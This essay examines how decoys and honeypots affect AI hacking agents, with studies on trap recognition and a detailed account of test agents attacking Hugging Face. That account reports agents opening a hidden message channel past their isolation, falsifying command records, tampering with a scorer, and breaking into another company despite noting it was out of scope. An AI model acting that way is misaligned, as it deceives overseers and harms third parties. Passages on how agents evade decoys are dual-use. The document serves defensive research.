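Anthropic is sceptical of defences that only make an attack tedious, such as limits on how fast a visitor can send requests, because an agent can work through them. To limit the damage after a break-in, it recommends credentials tied to particular hardware, access tokens that expire, and removing unneeded network connections. That part of its advice doesn't mention decoys either. The claim that Anthropic uses honeypots in its own security programme comes from Tracebit's October study, not from Anthropic.

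Anthropic's objection applies to tarpits and endless file systems, but much less to honeytokens. Suppose an agent finds one real key and nine false ones that look the same, and tries them in random order. On average it tries 4.5 false keys before the real one, which might delay it by five seconds. But it has a 90% chance of trying a false key first, which raises the alarm before it gets in. With m false keys and one real one, that chance is m/(m + 1). Patience doesn't help the agent, because it can only find out whether a key works by using it.

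OpenAI's speakers made a stronger claim, that the possibility of a honeytoken alone slows an agent down. For this effect to occur, the agent must suspect that there are decoys and try to avoid being caught. In Tracebit's own tests, telling agents that deception might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%, but Tracebit points out that defenders don't write the instructions an attacker gives an agent.

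## Do agents that expect traps avoid them?

An operator can warn an agent about decoys. For the warning to keep the agent away from the bicycle firm's false backup server, the agent must see evidence that the server is false, such as a reply that no real backup server would give. It must then recognise the server as a decoy from that evidence and leave it alone. Studies from 2026 suggest that agents often fail to recognise a decoy even when they have the evidence, and often don't avoid the decoys they do recognise.

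### Honeypots with published signs

Cordeiro and colleagues designed their agent, Rouxii, to study evidence and recognition separately. Rouxii's language model chooses which ready-made probes to run against a network, then classifies each service as real, false or absent. The researchers compared two versions with the same models, probes and networks. The model received only the raw results in one version, while in the other it also received a guide with labels marking known signs of honeypots and a rule for classifying them.

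The study tested three open-weight models on 11 network set-ups, which combined a fake SSH server, a real one and imitations of industrial equipment in different ways, and repeated every test 12 times. This produced 1,544 reports, 792 from the hacking tool Rouxii and the rest from two others, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy. The table shows how many fake services Rouxii's models correctly identified.

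| False service | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---:|---:|
| SSH server | 98/144 (68%) | 141/144 (98%) |
| Web page of an industrial controller | 82/216 (38%) | 215/216 (99.5%) |
| Three industrial protocols | 9/648 (1%) | 623/648 (96%) |
| All services | 189/1,008 (19%) | 979/1,008 (97%) |

The overall rise from 19% to 97% depends heavily on the mix of services. The models recognised most of the fake SSH servers on their own, probably because their training data contains a lot about SSH, but they recognised almost none of the services that used industrial protocols.

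Rouxii's software recorded at least one sign in 99.6% of the classified cases in each version, so the models without the guide usually had a sign available but failed to interpret it. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, rather than a lack of evidence, limits detection. But the guide changed more than the framing, because it explained the signs and supplied a rule to apply. The result is good evidence that models can use a guide to honeypots, but much weaker evidence about models that have only been told to expect traps. Neither version gave that warning by itself before the model classified the services.

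The guide also covered exactly the honeypots that the agents faced, which were Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot. All three are widely used open-source programs, and other researchers had already published the signs that identify them. All 1,008 tests were repeated encounters with these three programs.

A guide like this would help against many real honeypots, because defenders often neglect them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey that found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had not been updated in the previous 31 months. The guide would help much less against a privately written honeypot or a real machine that has no legitimate use. A false key in a settings file may show no sign of being fake.

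The models mistook a real service for a honeypot in one of 142 classifications (0.7%) with the guide, compared with seven of 142 without it. That difference could be due to chance, and all the classifications were of the same kind of target, a real SSH service. The researchers had no real industrial equipment, so they couldn't measure how often the guide would make an agent skip a real controller.

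### Attacking a known honeypot

After the classification, Cordeiro and colleagues told the models that honeypots were present and asked what they would do next. Models with the guide recommended attacking 225 of the 1,072 targets they had called honeypots (21%), compared with 53 of 196 (27%) for models without it. The guide had only a small effect on these recommendations but a clear one earlier in each run, when the models decided whether to sabotage a honeypot they had just identified. Models with the guide chose sabotage in 655 of 663 cases (99%), compared with 140 of 195 (72%) for those without it.

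These choices are not necessarily mistakes, because Rouxii offered attacking the honeypot as one of the options. They still help a defender who mainly wants a warning, since attacking a honeypot sets off the alarm even if the agent knows what it is.

Telling the models about honeypots did change many of their plans. Models with the guide switched to avoiding 40% of the targets they had planned to attack, compared with 23% for models without it. The targets included real services as well as honeypots, so some of these changes may have protected real machines.

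### Honeyquest for LLMs

Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) also found a wide gap between recognising a trap and avoiding it. Their white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*, summarises *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study they carried out at the security company Horizon3.ai. They gave 21 language models from ten providers the questionnaire that Kahlhofer and colleagues had designed for people, in which respondents mark the lines they would attack and the lines they think are traps. Each model answered each of the 174 questions three times, for a total of 10,962 answers.

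The models fell for traps in 78.5% of encounters, about twice the rate of the 47 people in the original study (37%). They also found real weaknesses more often, 77.6% of the time compared with 44% for people. Decoys had made people 22% less likely to find a real weakness, but the researchers found no such effect on the models. A model could mark the false key and the real flaw in the same answer.

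When a model's written reasoning mentioned a suspected trap, the model still fell for a trap 73.4% of the time. It acted on the suspicion and avoided the trap only 20% of the time. Models whose reasoning mentioned traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and fell for 68%.

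Some of this gap may come from counting attacks on suspected traps together with attacks on traps the agent didn't recognise. In one of the white paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.7 considered that an old version number might belong to a honeypot, but decided it was worth probing and attacked anyway. In another, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as traps and avoided them, but attacked a third line that was also a trap. In a third example, Opus 4.8 attacked a trap after stating that nothing looked like deliberate bait.

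Prinos, Brush and Denton conclude that capability doesn't protect a model from traps. Judging by their figures, though, it may help a little within a model family. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92% of traps, Opus 4.7 for 77% and Opus 4.8 for 73%. GPT-5.4 fell for 82% and GPT-5.5 for 72%. They also advise security managers to plant obvious bait, because the models took conspicuous credentials and keys 83% to 100% of the time. That advice would work less well against agents whose operators had told them to avoid anything that looks too easy.

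### Do the answers predict live behaviour?

The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered in a single turn, from one fixed prompt, with no tools or memory. As in the human study, a wrong mark had no consequences, so a model that only suspected a trap had little reason to hold back.

Whether an agent should attack a suspicious target depends on what it stands to lose. Let p be the probability that the target is a decoy, G what the operator gains by breaking into a real target, and L what the operator loses by touching a decoy. Attacking is worthwhile on average if

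(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L).

The questionnaire has no penalty for marking a decoy, so it makes sense to mark every line that has any chance of being real. But if the operator would lose nine times as much from getting caught as it would gain from a break-in, the agent should avoid anything with more than a 10% chance of being a decoy.

This could explain why the questionnaire results seem to conflict with Tracebit's live tests, in which just warning agents about deception made full compromise much rarer. According to hrbrmstr, the warning had a large effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which fell for 77% of traps in the questionnaire. An agent working in a live account may act as if it has something to lose. But the two studies also used different decoys, instructions and environments. Prinos, Brush and Denton call for more tests to separate these explanations.

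In other live tests, as in the questionnaire, agents often recognised a trap without changing their behaviour. GPT-4o went back to a loop of files after identifying it as a loop, and Qwen3.8-Flash returned to false flaws that it had decided to ignore. However, Opus 4.8 marked most of the questionnaire's traps for attack but never submitted a planted secret in the Gingerbread House tests, where its instructions included examples of suspicious shortcuts. The questionnaire is probably better at predicting whether an agent will touch a decoy than whether it will believe what it finds there.

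### An agent with a limited budget

A honeypot can waste an attacker's money as well as expose the attacker. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent should spend a fixed budget when some of its targets are honeypots. Their agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and had between $1 and $5 to pay for the model. Its list of 20 machines included 12 that were real and vulnerable and eight honeypots.

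Before attacking a machine, the agent runs an outside check, which gives the machine a score b between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looks. The agent drops any machine that scores below 0.5 and ranks the others by

s = bV − (1 − b)P − μC,

where V is the severity of the machine's apparent flaw on a scale from 0 to 1, P is a penalty for entering a honeypot, and C is what the agent has already spent on that machine. The weight μ rises when the agent spends faster than planned. The agent attacks the machine with the highest score. If it gets in, an inside check tests whether the machine behaves like a real one, and the agent leaves if the machine fails.

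The researchers set P at 0.438. Before the agent has spent anything, a machine with a severity of 0.9 that barely passes the outside check with b = 0.55 scores about 0.30. A machine with a severity of 0.6 and b = 0.9 scores about 0.50, so the agent attacks the less severe but safer target.

Caution about attractive targets was justified on this network. Ranking by severity alone put fewer real machines in the top three than a random order did, presumably because the honeypots appeared to have severe flaws. The outside check caught half of the honeypots and rejected no real machines.

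Xie and colleagues compared the full rule with choosing machines at random and with giving every machine an equal share of the budget. The table shows the average number of real machines that the agent broke into and confirmed.

| Budget | Random choice | Equal shares | Full rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
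| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

The agent could break into at most four of the 12 real machines, so the full rule came close to that limit at $5. But each average comes from only three runs, and the full rule's advantage over equal shares at $5 is 11 machines against nine in total.

The most important part of the rule was the deduction for money already spent, which is unrelated to honeypots. Removing it cut the average at $5 from 3.66 machines to 0.33. Removing the outside check reduced the average only to 3.33, although spending on honeypots more than tripled, and removing the inside check reduced it to 2.66. Without the deduction, the agent apparently stayed too long on machines where it was making no progress. An agent that gives up on any target that costs too much could escape many tarpits and endless file systems without recognising them as traps.

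The inside check made no mistakes, but the researchers' network setup made its task easier. The check tested whether a machine could do something that the researchers allowed on the real machines but blocked on the honeypots. A company may restrict its real servers in the same way for ordinary security reasons, and the agent would then mistake a real server for a honeypot and abandon it.

The budget rule also did little to keep the agent from being noticed. At $5, it still attacked 58% of the honeypots that had passed the outside check, the same share as with random choice. The outside check also sends requests to each machine, and on an internal network any request to a honeypot can raise an alarm. Xie and colleagues measured what the honeypots cost the attacker, but not how soon a defender would have noticed the attack.

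### When success is expensive to check

An agent that expects deception may still accept a false success if checking it takes too much effort. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*. They studied programs that try many prompts to make an AI system break its rules, not agents that break into networks. In these attacks, a judge model picks out the replies that look like successes, and the attacker can verify only a few of them. A defender that detects an attack can refuse or send a harmless reply that looks like a success.

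Let m be the probability that the defender misses an attack, h the probability that the judge accepts a real success, and f the probability that it accepts a false one. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt would work if it went undetected. The share of accepted replies that are real is then

η = mh / (mh + (1 − m)f).

If the attacker can verify K replies, its chance of finding a real success is at most

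1 − (1 − η)ᴷ,

however many prompts it tries.

Suppose the defender misses 5% of attacks, and the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 70% of false ones. Only about 6% of the accepted replies are real, so an attacker who can verify one reply has at most about a 6% chance of success. If the defender refused instead, and the judge recognised every refusal, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of at least one success. The protection weakens as the attacker verifies more replies, and with ten verifications the limit rises to 48%.

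The attacker can also make the judge stricter, but the judge would then reject more real successes too. If it accepted only 10% of false successes and 60% of real ones, the share of accepted replies that were real would rise from 6% to 24%. The attacker would then need 50% more attempts, on average, for each real success the judge accepts.

Soosahabi and Namsani tested the idea with three attack programs and two target models, using 50 harmful requests for each combination. The programs achieved verified success on 6% to 20% of the requests when the targets responded with refusals, and on 0% to 2% when they responded with false successes. One program, PAIR, accepted a false success and stopped working on 43 of the 50 requests for one target and 47 for the other.

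The analysis assumes that checking a result takes a lot of time or resources, and it excludes attacks in which the attacker can confirm success directly, such as by obtaining a key. It also assumes that, for any given reply, the defender's errors and the judge's are independent. For hacking agents, the analysis applies best to results that take a long time to verify, such as a suspected flaw in source code or a stolen database that may contain invented customers. It applies much less well to passwords, which an agent can try in a second. But if the password is a honeytoken, trying it raises an alarm, which the analysis does not take into account.

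### What suspicion costs

An agent that mistakes a real machine for a honeypot may skip it. On a network with 90 real machines, an agent with the 0.7% false-alarm rate of Rouxii's guided models would skip fewer than one on average. PentestGPT called the real SSH service a honeypot in 19 of the 101 cases where it reached a verdict. At that rate, an agent would skip about 17 of the 90.

PentestGPT and HackingBuddy had no guide, and their suspicions were no better than guesses. HackingBuddy flagged 31 of 198 false SSH servers as honeypots, but also 35 of 198 real ones. PentestGPT flagged eight of 144 false servers and 19 of 144 real ones. If either tool had been told to leave any server it suspected, it would have left real servers at least as often as false ones.

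Even a correct warning can make an attacker less effective, as happened with the professionals in the Tularosa study and with Qwen3.8-Flash when it searched code for flaws. Tracebit deliberately uses this effect in its false penetration-test report.

An operator could limit the loss by running a suspicious agent alongside a trusting one, which would attack the targets that the suspicious agent skipped. But the trusting agent would also touch the decoys, which would alert the defender to both agents.

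### Will stronger models learn the traps?

Attackers will probably get better at recognising traps that defenders publish. In the Rouxii study, adding published research to the instructions raised recognition to 97%, which suggests that attackers don't need to wait for a new model. Later models may recognise these traps without such instructions, since research papers and open-source honeypots can end up in their training data. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist planted instructions. The newer Claude and GPT models' better results in the questionnaire also suggest that recognition will improve, as does GPT-6 Astra's performance against Tracebit's traps.

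Defenders can respond by changing a honeypot once its signs are public, or by inventing names, files and replies that no model has been trained on. Some decoys would be hard to avoid even for an agent that knew everything published about deception. Companies leave real keys in settings files, and a false key can look exactly like a real one. The agent may know that such files sometimes contain honeytokens but still be unable to tell whether a particular key is false. If it avoids every key in settings files, it gives up one of the most common ways into a network.

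How wary of traps an attacker's agents should be depends on the attacker's aims. A criminal group that attacks thousands of firms loses little when one firm's honeypot catches an agent, so it can let its agents try everything. Spies who want to stay inside one network for months have far more to lose from a single alarm, so they are more likely to leave a real key untouched because it might be fake.

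## Can a trap expose or redirect the goal an agent is pursuing?

A defender may be able to infer something about an intruding agent's goal from how it responds to a trap. For example, a criminal's agent that tries every key it finds probably has a different goal from a spy's agent that avoids suspicious keys. Even the operator may not know an agent's goal exactly, because training can teach an agent to pursue something that only resembles what its developer intended.

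A proxy goal is the goal an agent actually pursues when it matches the assigned goal only under familiar conditions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when conditions change from those of training and the agent competently pursues the proxy goal instead of the assigned one. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions.

### The coin at the end of the level

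The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues gave agents 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

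The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But during training, an agent that headed for the end of the level earned as much as one that headed for the coin, so training did not favour the intended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and got the same result. It also found that a modest change in training prevented that result. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

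A single level can give a false impression of an agent's goal, because an agent that is only running to the end will still collect a coin in its path. Skill can also be mistaken for a goal. *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a way to prevent the problem, reports that a standard agent did slightly better than a baseline, but says it is plausible that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

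### Moved coins and counterfeit coins

Hacking agents often practise on ranges, which are networks built for exercises. A range usually hides a flag, a secret string that the agent retrieves to prove it broke in. If every flag on an agent's training ranges were real and every credential opened something, the agent would tend to earn the same reward for breaking into the system, collecting anything that looks like a flag, or trying every credential.

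Decoys change those conditions, much as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. An agent that had learned to collect flag-like strings would keep collecting them, even though a false flag doesn't prove a break-in.

But the moved coin was still in plain view, whereas a honeytoken is fake, so an agent that takes one may have exactly the goal its operator gave it and be mistaken about the token. For example, when ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine, it may have been pursuing any secret it could report, or it may have believed the secrets were real.

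Developers publish little about their training ranges, so outsiders can't be sure how many current agents trained without decoys. If the CoinRun results carry over, adding some false flags to training could remove this proxy goal. It might also teach agents to recognise decoys, in which case a defender could lose both the alarm and the evidence about the goal.

### What does taking a lure prove?

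An agent that takes a lure may be pursuing a proxy goal, obeying its operator, or failing to recognize the deception. For example, its operator may have told it to collect every credential it finds, and the defender usually can't see those instructions.

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is pursuing a particular proxy goal, and that otherwise it is pursuing its assigned goal. Let p be the probability that it takes the lure under the proxy goal and q the probability that it takes the lure under the assigned goal. If it takes the lure, the probability that it is pursuing the proxy goal becomes

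0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5q) = p / (p + q).

Consider an agent that is equally likely to be pursuing its assigned goal or a proxy goal, and that would take the lure 90% of the time under the proxy goal. If it would also take the lure 60% of the time under the assigned goal, seeing it do so raises the probability that it is pursuing the proxy goal from 0.5 to only 0.6. If it would take the lure only 10% of the time under the assigned goal, the probability rises to 0.9.

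A lure meant to expose a proxy goal must therefore serve that goal and be visibly useless for the assigned one. Otherwise, an agent pursuing its assigned goal may misread the lure and take it. Suppose 20% of such agents misread the lure, and 90% of those take it. Then q, the probability that an agent pursuing its assigned goal takes the lure, rises from 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

| Lure | p | q | Probability of the proxy goal if the agent takes it | If the agent leaves it |
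|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Useful for both goals | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Visibly useless for the assigned goal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The same, but one agent in five misreads it | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

When the lure is useful for both goals, the defender learns more if the agent leaves it alone than if the agent takes it. Almost every agent with the proxy goal would take it, so leaving it alone is good evidence against that goal.

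The answer also depends on the starting estimate. A defender who initially gave the proxy goal a 10% probability would raise it to only 50% after an agent took the better lure. Identifying the model could improve the starting estimate if someone has already studied its tendencies.

Several weak lures could in principle replace a strong one. If each taken lure multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, an agent would have to take six of them before the probability passed 90%. But this calculation assumes each decision is independent. An agent that mistakes one false key for a real one will probably mistake the next five as well, so the defender could become overconfident.

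The rule is hard to apply to a stranger's agent, because a defender who doesn't know the agent's assigned goal can't tell what would be useless for achieving it. The agents that sent their working memory to Amazon's decoys may have revealed their goals that way. Tracebit's lure, which prompts agents to declare their intentions, could also help, but the declared goal could be mistaken or deliberately false. Developers also test their own models with staged chances to misbehave, but they know the model's instructions and can often read its reasoning.

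### How long can a goal stay ambiguous?

Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed goal recognition design in 2014, which means arranging an environment so that an agent's actions reveal its goal as early as possible. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the most steps an agent can take along a best route to its goal that also fit a best route to another goal.

Suppose an intruder wants either the customer database or the payroll file on the bicycle firm's network. Either way, its shortest route is to enter the web server, read a settings file, connect to the file server and open the right folder. The routes share their first three steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. If the administrator moves the payroll file to another server and puts its address in a different settings file, the routes share only the first step, and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 1.

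Defenders could apply this method to proxy goals by placing the lure where an agent has to turn away from its assigned target to reach it. An agent pursuing its assigned goal then has a reason to ignore the lure, because the detour takes time. If the lure is on the way to the target, an agent pursuing either goal will take it, so the lure won't show which goal the agent has.

Decoys meant to raise alarms belong on the attacker's route, but an alarm from one of them reveals little about where the attacker was going. A defender who wants to detect an attacker and also learn its goal needs decoys both on the route and in places where a visit would indicate the goal.

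The original method assumes that an agent takes an optimal route to its goal. Later versions allow a limited number of wasted steps, but many attacking agents waste far more. An agent that opens nearly everything it finds will open both settings files whatever its goal is, so the defender would learn more from what it does with the contents, or from making it choose one option and give up the other.

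### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented real case of agents pursuing something other than their assigned goal. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a flag from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited that way, though they did not intend to include impossible tasks.

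*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

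OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents installed software through a shared store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised that it could leave messages there in the names of folders. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them calculate the right flag for any task without attacking anything.

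The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not included that check, yet the agents spent days looking for ways to get past it by replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying the records of their own commands and tampering with the scorer.

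Some agents thought that recordings of earlier test runs, stored on Hugging Face, might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found two working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers return unrelated files, and another agent was later able to run its own code there. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

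Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*. The agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of machines. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

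### Did the agents want the answers or the scorer?

Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. Earlier reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote on 29 July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

They based this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or recordings of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 expressed interest in both. About 60% seemed mainly to want to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% seemed mainly to want solutions or recordings.

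Those percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack. They also considered the two motives hard to tell apart, because an agent could want another agent's recording to learn about the scorer.

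The agents' behaviour supports the conclusion even without the labels. They could already calculate any flag, so they didn't need to steal one. They might still have wanted a worked solution that would look legitimate, but many were confident that their tasks were impossible and so had no such solution. Information about the scorer would have been useful for any task.

The data they took from Hugging Face fits both explanations. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. This does suggest they were not ordinary data thieves, who would probably have taken more. In this case the defender could learn something about the intruders' purpose without a trap, from what they left alone.

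### Was it goal misgeneralisation?

The most plausible proxy goal is a passing score. Exploiting the specified flaw also earns a pass when the task is solvable, but an impossible task separates the two goals, as moving the coin did in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. An agent pursuing only the assigned task would have reported that it couldn't be done.

The agents had little reason to misunderstand the task, because their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and said that any other method would fail. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A calculated flag clearly could not demonstrate the specified flaw, so the agents' efforts to make one look legitimate are better evidence of a proxy goal than a stolen honeytoken would be.

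But the agents did not act only to pass their own tests. Some ended their runs early to gather information for the others, often after deciding they would probably fail anyway. Among the 100 agents, 21 decisions to join the attack were attributed at least partly to helping peers, and 25 at least partly to an assignment from another agent. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

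It is also unclear whether the agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did. If their training sometimes rewarded successful cheating, they may have learned what it rewarded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is true under either explanation.

Telling the explanations apart would require the training records. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for investigations into what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training produces them. However, the agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a plausible explanation of the attack, but nobody has established it.

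### Did decoys play any part?

The investigators' report doesn't mention any decoys planted by OpenAI or Hugging Face. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the investigation didn't cover how well the companies' safeguards worked. The summary in tl;dr sec doesn't mention any decoys either, and Hugging Face largely credits its own AI systems with detecting the intrusion.

The agents set traps themselves, though. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch it. One agent proposed leaving behind a script that would message the board when anything read the flag file. Early versions raised false alarms when agents opened their own flag files, but one script eventually captured the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

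The agents also treated the calculated flags much as a cautious intruder would treat honeytokens. They believed the scorer would disqualify any agent recorded as having seen its flag too early. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

A fake dataset called "ExploitGym solutions" would probably have attracted these agents, but it would not have revealed their main motive, since at least 86 of the 100 expressed interest in both the scorer and solutions or recordings. A better test would have made them choose between two decoys, one with what looked like the scorer's code but no solutions, and one with worked solutions but no information about the scorer.

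Even then, the responses of 700 agents would not have been independent. After one agent reproduced the first exploit and posted it, hundreds of others switched to attacking Hugging Face. One agent's interest in a decoy, or its discovery that the decoy was false, could have spread in the same way.

### Redirecting actions is not changing goals

A trap changes what an agent observes, and therefore what it does next, but not the operator's instructions or the model's training. An agent that spends two hours in a fake file system may still be trying to reach the customer database. A defender could test this by removing the lure and watching whether the agent goes back to its original target.

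An instruction planted in a trap may redirect an agent for the rest of the run if the agent treats it as its task. The next run starts again from the operator's instructions, unless the harness carries the planted text over in its memory. In either case, proxy goals the model learned in training would remain, because changing them would normally require further training, which a defender can't carry out on an attacker's model.

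The Hugging Face attack shows how much an agent's actions can change while its goal stays the same. One agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea, but the attack still went ahead. The objector was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

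The imaginary check had a much larger effect. A false belief about the scorer kept hundreds of agents busy for days, as a good decoy might, but it also led them to break into another company, Hugging Face. If they had known that the scorer checked only the flag, they would probably have submitted their calculated flags and had much less reason to attack the company. Blocking an agent from its goal can send it somewhere more dangerous, so a defender who redirects an agent should also control where it can go next.

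A defender who knows the proxy goal may be able to satisfy it harmlessly. An agent pursuing only a passing score might stop if a decoy scorer reported a pass. This would end the attack without changing the agent's goal, but it would fail if the agent detected that the pass was false.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have used a honeypot to isolate an attacking agent's proxy goal. Decoy studies have measured what agents touched, what they reported and whether they broke in, but not which of several goals explained their behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that an attacker's actions on a honeypot might reveal its intent and objectives, but they report results only for identifying the model and harness.

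An experiment could train two copies of the same model, so that the researchers know how the agents' training differed. One copy would train on ranges where retrieving the flag always required exploiting the specified flaw. The other would train on ranges where some flags were available by other means but earned no reward, which would correspond to varying the position of the coin. If the CoinRun results carry over, the first copy should be more likely to pursue flags for their own sake.

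Both copies would then face new tasks with instructions to demonstrate that a specified flaw gives access to a program. A nearby honeypot would hold a file with the correct flag, clearly labelled as the graders' copy, and a note that submitting it would not demonstrate the flaw. The researchers would count how often each copy submitted the flag without exploiting the program. Reading the file should not count, because a diligent agent might read everything.

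The agents would also need an honest alternative to submitting the flag, such as a button for reporting that a task is impossible, and some of the tasks should be impossible. Without that option, an agent might submit the flag only because it had nothing else to submit.

Several further conditions would help to rule out other explanations:

- With an equally prominent file that serves neither goal, the researchers could measure how often agents take things out of curiosity.
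- With the same flag disguised as a genuine find, they could measure how often agents are simply fooled.
- With explicit instructions to obtain the flag by any means, they could estimate p, the probability of taking the lure when the flag really is the goal.
- With a question after each run about what the flag would prove, they could exclude agents that had misread the label.

Detecting the effect of a strong lure would not take many runs. If 18 of 20 agents in one group submitted the flag and 2 of 20 in the other did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If the counts were 18 and 12 instead, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, because two trained copies could differ for reasons unrelated to the flags.

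A final stage could distinguish redirection from a change of goal. The researchers would tell the agent that the flag it had taken didn't count, then let it choose between working on the specified flaw and looking for another flag. If the agent returned to the flaw, it probably took the lure by mistake or for convenience. If the agent looked for another flag and the copy with the varied training did not, that would be good evidence of a proxy goal.
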